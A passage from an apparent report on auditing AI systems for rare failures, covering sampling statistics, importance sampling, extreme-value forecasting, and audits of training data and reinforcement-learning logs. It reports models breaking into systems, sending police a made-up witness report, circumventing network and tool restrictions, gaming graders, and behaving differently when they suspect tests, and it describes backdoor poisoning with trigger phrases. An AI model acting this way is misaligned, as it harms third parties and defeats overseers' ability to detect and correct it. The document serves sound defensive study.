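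Planted failures also reveal when a screen has stopped working. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges during that time. A screen that is off produces no flags, just like a working screen with nothing to flag, but one planted failure a day would have exposed the fault within a day or so.

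#### Using a second screen

Another check comes from wildlife biology, where researchers estimate a population's size by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. Suppose a second screen, built on different principles, catches 15 catastrophic runs, and 12 of them are among the 16 that the first screen caught. The first screen then appears to catch 12 in 15 catastrophic runs, or 80%, so the log probably contains about 20.

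This estimate assumes that the screens' errors are independent. If both screens tend to miss the same subtle cases, the cases they catch will overlap too much, and the auditor will underestimate the total. Two language models with similar instructions are therefore a poor choice for this check, and a model paired with a search of network records would be better.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own logs

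In July 2026, Anthropic left the first review of about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models to an AI agent, because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed one break-in from January, which came to light only in August.

The September review covered a deliberately broad set of about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

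The first stage has a sound basis, since an agent can hardly attack a system on the internet without some address appearing in the record. The second stage depends on Claude's judgement. The scan found all four known incidents, but this is a small test. It supports a catch rate of at least 47% with 95% confidence, because a screen with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all four. Even that bound is generous, because the four incidents were alike and the company knew about them when it ran the scan.

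Random checks could add little at this scale. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the rest could still contain about 470,000 failures. The company would learn far more about its screen by planting a few hundred varied break-ins.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of unwanted behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Anthropic judged these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins, so they don't contradict the September result, but they show how much that result depended on its definition of failure.

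The October findings came from widening the search again. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese trade report, the review that began in July focused on hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic later extended it to tests on live websites, its own staff's use of Claude, and training exercises with internet access. ITmedia doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the cases.

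On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up witness report about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this more than two months later, on 28 September, according to the police statement in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

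The delay was probably partly because the company searched hacking exercises first, and this was an ordinary web task. The model's instructions also barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms, so a grader that checked only for broken instructions could have passed the run. An outside complaint was also unlikely, because the police website had marked the report as spam and never forwarded it.

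## Estimating rare failures by generating new outputs

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false report to the Philadelphia police in a single run. Nobody can tell from one run whether the model would do the same on one attempt in ten or one in a million. An auditor who can run the model could set up a copy of the website, so that no police force receives the reports, then give the model the same task thousands of times and count the false reports. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also make a failure artificially common, measure how often it occurs, and use that to estimate its normal rate.

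### Rare prompts and rare answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. If Q(c) is the chance that the model fails on prompt c, the expected failure rate in a log is the average of Q(c) over the prompts users sent.

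Very different patterns can produce the same average. Here are three ways the agent in the running example could produce 20 catastrophic runs a month, if we treat the instructions that start a run as its prompt.

| Pattern of failure | Chance that 1,000 random prompts include one that can fail this way | Answers needed to such a prompt for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts always fail | 1% | 1 |
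| 2,000 prompts fail 1 time in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| All 2,000,000 prompts fail 1 time in 100,000 | 100% | about 300,000 |

Generating more answers does not help with the first pattern, because the hard part is finding the 20 prompts. For the last pattern, the auditor can use any prompt but needs a large number of answers to it.

The estimate of an overall failure rate can also stop changing much while many of the failing prompts are still unknown. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of answers were unsafe with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150 answers per prompt, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing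 prompts rose from 84 to 290.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five open models each generate 10,000 answers to each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The requests used none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. For comparison, they also generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next token.

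| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer when the model answers once | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So testing only one answer per prompt can hide large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have similar values in the first column, and Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 have roughly similar values there, but both pairs differ in the second column.

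Some of the increase could be due to the grader, a small language model trained for the purpose. If it wrongly flagged only 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 answers. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader does better than that. Only 17.9% of prompts had a flagged answer, so the grader can have wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers, though it may make more mistakes with other models. Anyone who counts prompts with at least one failure in thousands of answers should have people check the flagged answers.

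### How importance sampling works

Testing a model with 10,000 answers to each of 313 prompts requires 3.13 million answers, and would still usually miss a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 answers to any one prompt. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a different distribution, in which failures are common.

Take one prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The chance of a failure is then

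Q = Σ p(x) h(x)

summed over all possible answers. Now let q(x) be the probability of the same answer under another model, called the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

Q = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

But this is the average of h(x) p(x)/q(x) over answers drawn from the proposal. The auditor can therefore draw k answers from it and calculate

estimated Q = (1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x) / q(x)

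over those answers. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. It plays the same part as the weight of 1/π that an auditor gives to logged runs selected with unequal chances. Auditors can calculate it exactly if they can see both models' token probabilities, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

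Suppose the original model fails on a prompt 1 time in 10,000, and the proposal fails 1 time in 10 but produces the same failures in the same proportions. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001. In 500 answers from the proposal, the auditor finds about 50 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate is typically off by about 13%. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 550,000 answers to reach the same accuracy.

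Real proposals don't preserve the proportions, so the weights vary and the saving is smaller. The best possible proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal Q, and a single answer would give the exact result. Nobody can build that proposal without already knowing the failures, but a good proposal comes close to it by failing often and producing failures in roughly the same proportions as the original model.

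Angell and colleagues make their proposals by changing the original model's internal activity while it writes, so that it is less likely to refuse. They can also blend the altered model with the original, or use it only for the start of an answer. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but moves the proposal further from the original, which makes the weights more uneven. They balance these two effects with an automatic search that uses a tenth of the prompts.

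The reported estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two milder failures, flattery and made-up facts, and was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method would be most useful. The benchmark was 10,000 directly sampled answers per prompt. One harmful answer among 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so matching that figure is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The comparison also left out prompts for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, which would be about four fifths of the prompts for Olmo-3-7B, judging by the table above.

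### Missing failures and uneven weights

Importance sampling is right on average, but a particular estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure on a prompt, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The proposal produces the first kind in a tenth of its answers but the second in only 1 answer in 100,000. An auditor who draws 1,000 answers from the proposal will find about 100 failures of the first kind. About 99% of the time, the auditor will find none of the second kind, and the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. The other 1% of the time, a failure of the second kind will turn up with a weight of 5 and raise the estimate to about 1 in 200, fifty times the true rate.

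The 99 low estimates would also look precise, since each rests on about 100 failures with similar weights.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports both kinds of error in practice. It also presents ALE, a method for failures that safety training has made rare. ALE needs the token probabilities of an earlier and a later version of a model, taken before and after the training or at two points during it. It uses the difference between them to build a series of models that starts at the later version, gradually reverses the effect of the training until it reaches the earlier version, and then continues in the same direction. A number α marks each model's position in the series. The later version is at −1 and the earlier one at 0, and the failure becomes more common as α rises.

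ALE measures the failure rate at one position, α\*, where failures are common, and extrapolates down to the two real models. If P(α) is the failure rate at position α, the extrapolation is

P(α) ≈ P(α\*) × exp[(α − α\*) s]

where s is the slope of ln P at α\*. A second measurement would give the slope, but ALE gets it from the failures already in the sample. P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failures drawn at that position, of the slope of each failure's own log-probability. The software can calculate those slopes from token probabilities it already has.

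In one example, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Of 1,024 answers, 124 (12%) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the later model, 5.5 steps away, would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3, so the method depends on the line staying straight.

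The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts, for failure rates down to a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate. All 41 estimates were for one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

They also applied importance sampling to the same answers. The table shows five of the cases, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 means perfect agreement. Coverage is the share of the real model's failures for which the same program also appeared in the sample from the altered model.

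| Direct failure rate | Coverage | ALE's extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first case, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, with a 95% interval of only 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. The auditor couldn't have detected the error from the sample. In the second case, most of the estimate came from one rare failure with a large weight. A version of Angell and colleagues' approach, which uses extra labels to choose its proposal, also gave a rate about 60 times too low in the first case. This version used the same series of altered models, and their original method might have covered more kinds of failure. Importance sampling was usually the more accurate method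 where coverage was nearly complete, but an auditor can't calculate coverage without the direct count that these methods are meant to replace.

One safeguard is to draw half of the answers from the original model. The combined probability of any answer is then at least p(x)/2, so no weight can exceed 2, and the result is never much worse than direct sampling with half as many answers. This works only if each whole answer comes from one model. Mixing the two models equally at each token instead gives a weight limit that doubles with every token and soon becomes too large to be useful. The safeguard also won't reveal a rare failure that the proposal misses. If 500 answers from the original model contain no new kind of failure, such failures could still occur in up to 0.6% of answers.

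Grading mistakes distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. In the example with weights of 0.001, harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.1, so wrongly flagging one harmless answer among the 500 raises the estimate by about 0.002, more than twenty times the true failure rate. People should check the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

### Forecasting failures on prompts nobody has tested

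Importance sampling measures the risk of one prompt at a time, but users will send millions of prompts that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the highest risk among those prompts from a much smaller test. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

They first estimate Q, the chance of failure, for each test prompt, and convert it to a score:

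ψ = −ln(−ln Q)

The score rises as Q rises. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approaches one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls off exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ b − kψ

They fit the constants b and k to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n, which gives a score of (ln n + b)/k. Converting back to a probability gives

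−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−1/k)

where C is e^(−b/k). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of test prompts have at least a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing a failure, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 3,000 chance. Then −ln Q falls from 10 to 8, which is a factor of 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 again gives 6.4, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is e^(−6.4), or about 1 in 600. Repeating this step gives about 1 in 170 for 100,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for a million.

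To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from as few as 100 prompts and compared them with results on up to 90,000 others. Most of these tests used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. They forecast three quantities and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives errors as typical factors, converted from the average errors in powers of ten.

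| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

For the worst prompt, the typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to a factor of about 22 with 1,000.

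Jones and colleagues call these forecasts high-quality, and they are clearly better than the alternative, but their accuracy is uneven. For the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The overall average error was so large that the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

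The method did better where the probabilities were higher. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. When no instructions in the small test made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst instructions was typically off by a factor of only 1.5. However, multiple-choice answers may not reflect what an agent would do.

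The third row of the table is closest to what the auditor in the running example wants to know. The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause one, because small risks add up over many prompts.

The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same source as the later ones, so they will fail if attackers change their methods or customers find new uses for the model. They can also fail without any such change. Suppose the agent breaks into systems only when a customer connects one unusual tool, which happens in 1 run in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly include no such run, and the ten highest scores will come from prompts with some other weakness. A line fitted to those scores can't predict the break-ins. Even without such a group of rare runs, the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next, and the method gives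 no margin of error. Its tests covered deployments up to 900 times as large as the evaluation, but the month's 2,000,000 runs are 2,000 times the 1,000 test prompts.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their importance-sampling estimates, without relying on one particular harmful sentence. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the StrongREJECT prompts 25 times each, and used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because a random split would have put rewordings of nearly every original prompt in both parts.

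Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest of the 25 rewordings of that question, the estimate was 28%. Direct sampling can't confirm a figure as low as 1 in 8 million, but when the researchers directly sampled answers to the riskiest rewordings, they quickly found harmful ones. A low estimate for one wording of a request is therefore poor evidence about how the model will respond to other wordings.

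### Working with less access

An outside auditor may only be able to send prompts and read answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates small probabilities under that restriction by dividing a rare event into several less rare steps. Its rare events are answers of at least a certain length, because a rambling 20,000-token answer wastes a lot of money.

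The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It makes small changes to those prompts to produce 900 new ones, accepting a change only if the answer is still at least as long as the shortest of the 100. It then repeats the process with the longest tenth of the new set, so each round reaches an event ten times rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cut-offs after three rounds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 23% of the final set reached the target of 6,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 1 in 4,300. This estimate required 3,700 answers, and direct sampling would have found about one such case in the same number.

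In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct count. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate at rates much lower than those they compared. They mention results from as few as 200 answers, but these are for models that failed on at least a tenth of the prompts, where ordinary counting is enough.

The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Length is ideal for this, but a break-in has no obvious equivalent, so an auditor would have to invent one, such as the number of steps the agent had taken towards it. The prompts are also artificial strings of 40 tokens, which a mathematical rule generates from random numbers using a small model's vocabulary. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Changing the small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues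 say their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often users will meet the problem.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a related technique from physics, called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The technique moves step by step from one text to another, favouring those with extreme scores, and then corrects for that preference. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments measured the readability of stories written by a very small model, so it is not yet known how well the method works for safety failures.

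#### Proving that a failure is possible

All these estimates can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer. They treat all the possible answers to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. They search the tree for harmful branches, using the model's internal activity as a guide, and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so it is a lower bound however poor the search is.

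The program proved that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, at its normal level of randomness, had at least about a 4 in 10 million probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about making an explosive. Direct sampling with the same budget produced roughly 70 answers, none harmful, which gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true probability could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A lower bound can show that a model isn't perfectly safe on a prompt, but it can't show that failures are rare. The grader in this case was a list of three forbidden phrases, so the proof covers only answers that contain at least one of them.

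#### Choosing which prompts to test again

An auditor who can generate many answers for only some prompts has to choose which prompts to use. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a simple program on the first five answers to each AIRBench prompt, then used it to rank the prompts that hadn't yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well for Qwen, at 24%, and is easier.

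This is a useful saving, but most of the hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth. The automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers, so some of the newly discovered failures were probably grading mistakes. The ranking also doesn't provide failure rates.

The table compares the methods by the access they need and how well they have performed.

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rates reached | Measured error |
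|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 with a direct check, far lower without one | Close to direct counts for most prompts that had any failures |
| Extreme-value forecast, Jones and colleagues | A failure probability for each test prompt | Worst of 90,000 prompts | Typically a factor of 47 for dangerous questions |
| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | A few in 100,000 | Within a factor of three in 37 of 41 cases |
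| Stepwise search, Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and answers only | About 1 in 4,300 | Averages within the direct intervals in four comparisons |
| Proved lower bound, Nazeri and colleagues | Token probabilities and internal activity | No lower limit | Never too high, but possibly far too low |
| Ranking prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater | Prompts and answers only | Gives no rates | Top tenth held 25% and 19% of hidden failures |

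Nobody has tested these methods on the same failures, so their errors aren't directly comparable. For a developer who wants to know whether safety training worked, ALE has the best record at low failure rates. An outsider without access to token probabilities has far fewer options.

### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Every estimate so far starts from failures already produced, or from prompts with a measurable chance of producing one. The non-profit Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such estimates may not be enough for the worst failures. A model might behave well whenever it suspects a test, and cause harm only when it is confident that the situation is real. Even a very good search might then find no failing input. But such a model would probably mistake a test for a real situation now and then, so its chance of failing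 would still be higher than an honest model's. An auditor who could calculate that chance from the network itself could distinguish the two models without seeing a failure.

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The Center proposes to describe a whole distribution of inputs, for example by the average of each number and how the numbers vary together, instead of feeding in one prompt at a time. A formula then predicts the distribution after each layer in turn. The final layer is a detector for catastrophic outputs, so the distribution predicted for that layer gives the probability that the detector goes off.

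The Center illustrates the possible gain with a detector that goes off only if 20 features are active at once. If each feature is active 1 time in 100, independently of the others, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 1 in 10^40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100. A model that sometimes decides to cause harm might well activate many of them together, so the method has to detect that kind of connection. The method also needs a detector that catches most catastrophes and that a useful model almost never sets off, and the Center says it doesn't yet know how to build one.

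*Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, a set of conference slides, describes a simpler way to estimate the chance that a model's next token will be a particular rare one. For each prompt in a sample, the researchers split the model's scores for all tokens into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one at right angles to it. They then combine every first part with every second part and count how often the rare token gets the highest score. From 1,000 prompts, they get 1,000,000 combinations, which can reveal events too rare to appear among the original 1,000. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and if they aren't, many of those combinations could never occur.

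These methods did better than plain sampling, but the Center acknowledged that they hadn't beaten importance sampling. It has since gone back to simpler problems. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes its new focus on outperforming random sampling as a way to understand what networks produce. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, presents the conjecture behind it, that a method based on a network's structure should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, and at least as well.

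The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports much better estimates than random sampling gives, and includes a demonstration with low probabilities. But the networks are simple and untrained, with random weights. Nobody can yet use the approach to audit a trained language model.

### Using these methods on real prompts and agents

Like the public safety tests, most of these experiments used prompts written to provoke failures. The auditor in the running example would instead draw prompts at random from the log and average the estimates of Q. With 1,000 prompts and 500 new answers to each, a machine would have to grade 500,000 answers, and people would check the flagged ones with the largest weights. The auditor would still probably miss a failure confined to 20 of the month's 2,000,000 prompts.

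Failure rates are harder to estimate for agent runs than for single answers because agent runs are longer. Suppose that at each token the ratio of the two models' probabilities is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. After 50 tokens, the weights typically differ from their median by a factor of about 2. After 5,000 tokens, the factor is over 1,000, and a few runs will dominate the estimate. Altering the model only at the point where a run might go wrong would limit the problem, but the auditor would need to know where that point is. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their method to multi-turn conversations, with a second model playing the user, but they tested the method only on single answers.

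The auditor would also have to replace the customer's files, the websites and the other tools with copies, so that an agent made more likely to delete files or break into systems doesn't do real damage. If the copies are unconvincing, the agent may treat the run as an exercise. This could raise the measured rate of break-ins, since in Anthropic's incidents models attacked real systems partly because they believed they were in a simulation. It would lower the rate if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. To check the copies, the auditor could first replay a few hundred ordinary runs with the unaltered model and see whether it behaves as it did in the log.

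## Auditing training data and training logs

An auditor can estimate how often a model fails by running it many times, but this seldom reveals why it fails. The cause may lie in the model's training, and developers keep several kinds of training records that an auditor can sample.

| Record | Unit | Question a sample can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | One document | How much of the material is unusable or harmful? |
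| Labels by people or models | One labelled item | How often are the labels wrong? |
| Reinforcement-learning episodes | One attempt at a task, with its score | How did the model earn its scores? |
| Run logs, checkpoints and settings | One stretch of the training run | Did the developer train the model as it claims? |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model from partway through training.

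Training documents can come from many sources. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, data from users who had opted in, and material it generated itself. An auditor should sample each source separately, because web pages and contractors' answers tend to contain different kinds of errors. The acceptance plans described earlier work well for labels, since label errors are usually common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred.

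### Small samples of web text

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked 205 collections of text from five public datasets, each covering a single language or pair of languages. Software had gathered the text from the web and sorted it by language, and hardly anyone had checked it line by line. For each collection, 51 volunteers shared the work of checking 100 random lines, or all the lines if there were fewer. They marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. They found no correct lines in 15 of the collections.

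A hundred lines are enough for that conclusion. If none of them is correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of correct lines in the collection, whether it has ten thousand lines or a hundred million. For a collection that is half correct, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is still small enough to decide against using it. An English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, though a volunteer working with a dictionary in an unfamiliar language might need two hours.

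By sampling each language separately, the volunteers found seven languages in OSCAR, one of the five datasets, in which none of the sampled lines were correct. Across the languages they sampled, 87% of lines were correct when every language counted equally, but 99% when languages were weighted by size. An auditor who drew lines from the whole dataset would have seen something close to the higher figure and probably missed those seven languages. Neither figure describes all of OSCAR, because Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest languages.

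The same samples provide little information about rare content. The volunteers found no offensive sentences among 2,214 from ParaCrawl, a dataset of translations. Even if those had been a random sample of its 521 million sentences, up to about 700,000 could still have been offensive.

### Finding 250 poisoned documents

An attacker may need very few documents to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. Each of their poisoned documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

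The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

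Reading documents at random is a poor defence against this. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 250 poisoned ones are 1 in 400,000, so a sample of 3,000 has less than a 1% chance of including any. To have a 95% chance, an auditor would need to read about 1.2 million documents, which would take one person about ten years at a minute each. That is about 1.2% of the corpus, and the percentage is the same for larger corpora, so the auditor's work grows as developers use more text, while the attacker still needs only about 250 documents.

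The reader might also fail to recognise a poisoned document. About 5% of the text in mC4, another dataset that Kreutzer and colleagues audited, was not language, so a poisoned page of gibberish would hardly stand out.

Random reading works better on the small datasets that developers use for *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model. When Souly and colleagues used poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones would be 1 in 40, and a random sample of about 120 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The number an attacker needs may differ for subtler backdoors, or for models well above 13 billion parameters.

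If the auditor knows what the bad items look like, a machine can search the whole collection. LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, contains more than 5 billion pairs of images and text, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it for images of child sexual abuse. The search used classifiers and *hash matching*, which compares a short fingerprint of each file with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which were confirmed as abuse images, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). An auditor drawing at random would have to look at about 15 million images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the roughly 1,000 confirmed images. The search also showed which items to delete,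 and the dataset later reappeared with thousands of links removed.

Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, and Thiel's search covered only part of the dataset. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) concluded that thousands more probably remained. Hash matching also can't find a newly invented backdoor, which has no known fingerprints. A program could instead look for odd phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, since the attack depends on repeating the trigger. But ordinary web pages also repeat many odd phrases, so people would have to sort through many false alarms.

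### How developers review training episodes

In reinforcement learning, a model can find ways to earn reward that its developers never intended, which they call *reward hacking*. In March 2025, the OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* described manual monitoring as the only general strategy against it so far, and one unlikely to scale. Two months later Anthropic included a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning in its system card for Claude Opus 4. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

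By April 2026, models were doing most of the reading in these audits. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated every summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training. The table gives the published rates and the expected number of cases in random samples of two sizes.

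| Behaviour | Share of training episodes | In 3,000 episodes | In 300,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access that the task had blocked | 0.2% | 6 | 600 |
| Trying to get around network restrictions | 0.05% | 1.5 | 150 |
| Succeeding in getting around them | 0.01% | 0.3 | 30 |

In the network cases, the model accessed the internet and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut on its task. Anthropic called this highly concerning, though in every case it observed, the model used the access only for the task. A team that read 3,000 random episodes would have had a 74% chance of seeing no successful case, so automated reading made a real difference. But a summary can omit the one command that matters, and the reported rates depend on how often the tool detected these cases. Anthropic's account doesn't include the total number of episodes or the number of transcripts people read in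 full.

Anthropic also found that in a small number of episodes, the model's internal activity suggested it was working out how a grader would score it and, in one case, how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning, so neither people nor automated systems could have caught it by reading the transcripts.

A reviewer can also miss a common fault by checking the wrong record. The safety research group Redwood Research describes such a fault in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) to the program that sets the reward. Developers try to avoid this because a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful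 to monitors. The fault went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

When 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The several hundred thousand transcripts that Anthropic sampled probably included well over 10,000 affected ones. But the reviewers were looking at what the model did, and the fault was in what the grader received. To find it, an auditor would have to compare each episode's reasoning with the text sent to the grader. This comparison takes no judgement, so a program can do it for every episode.

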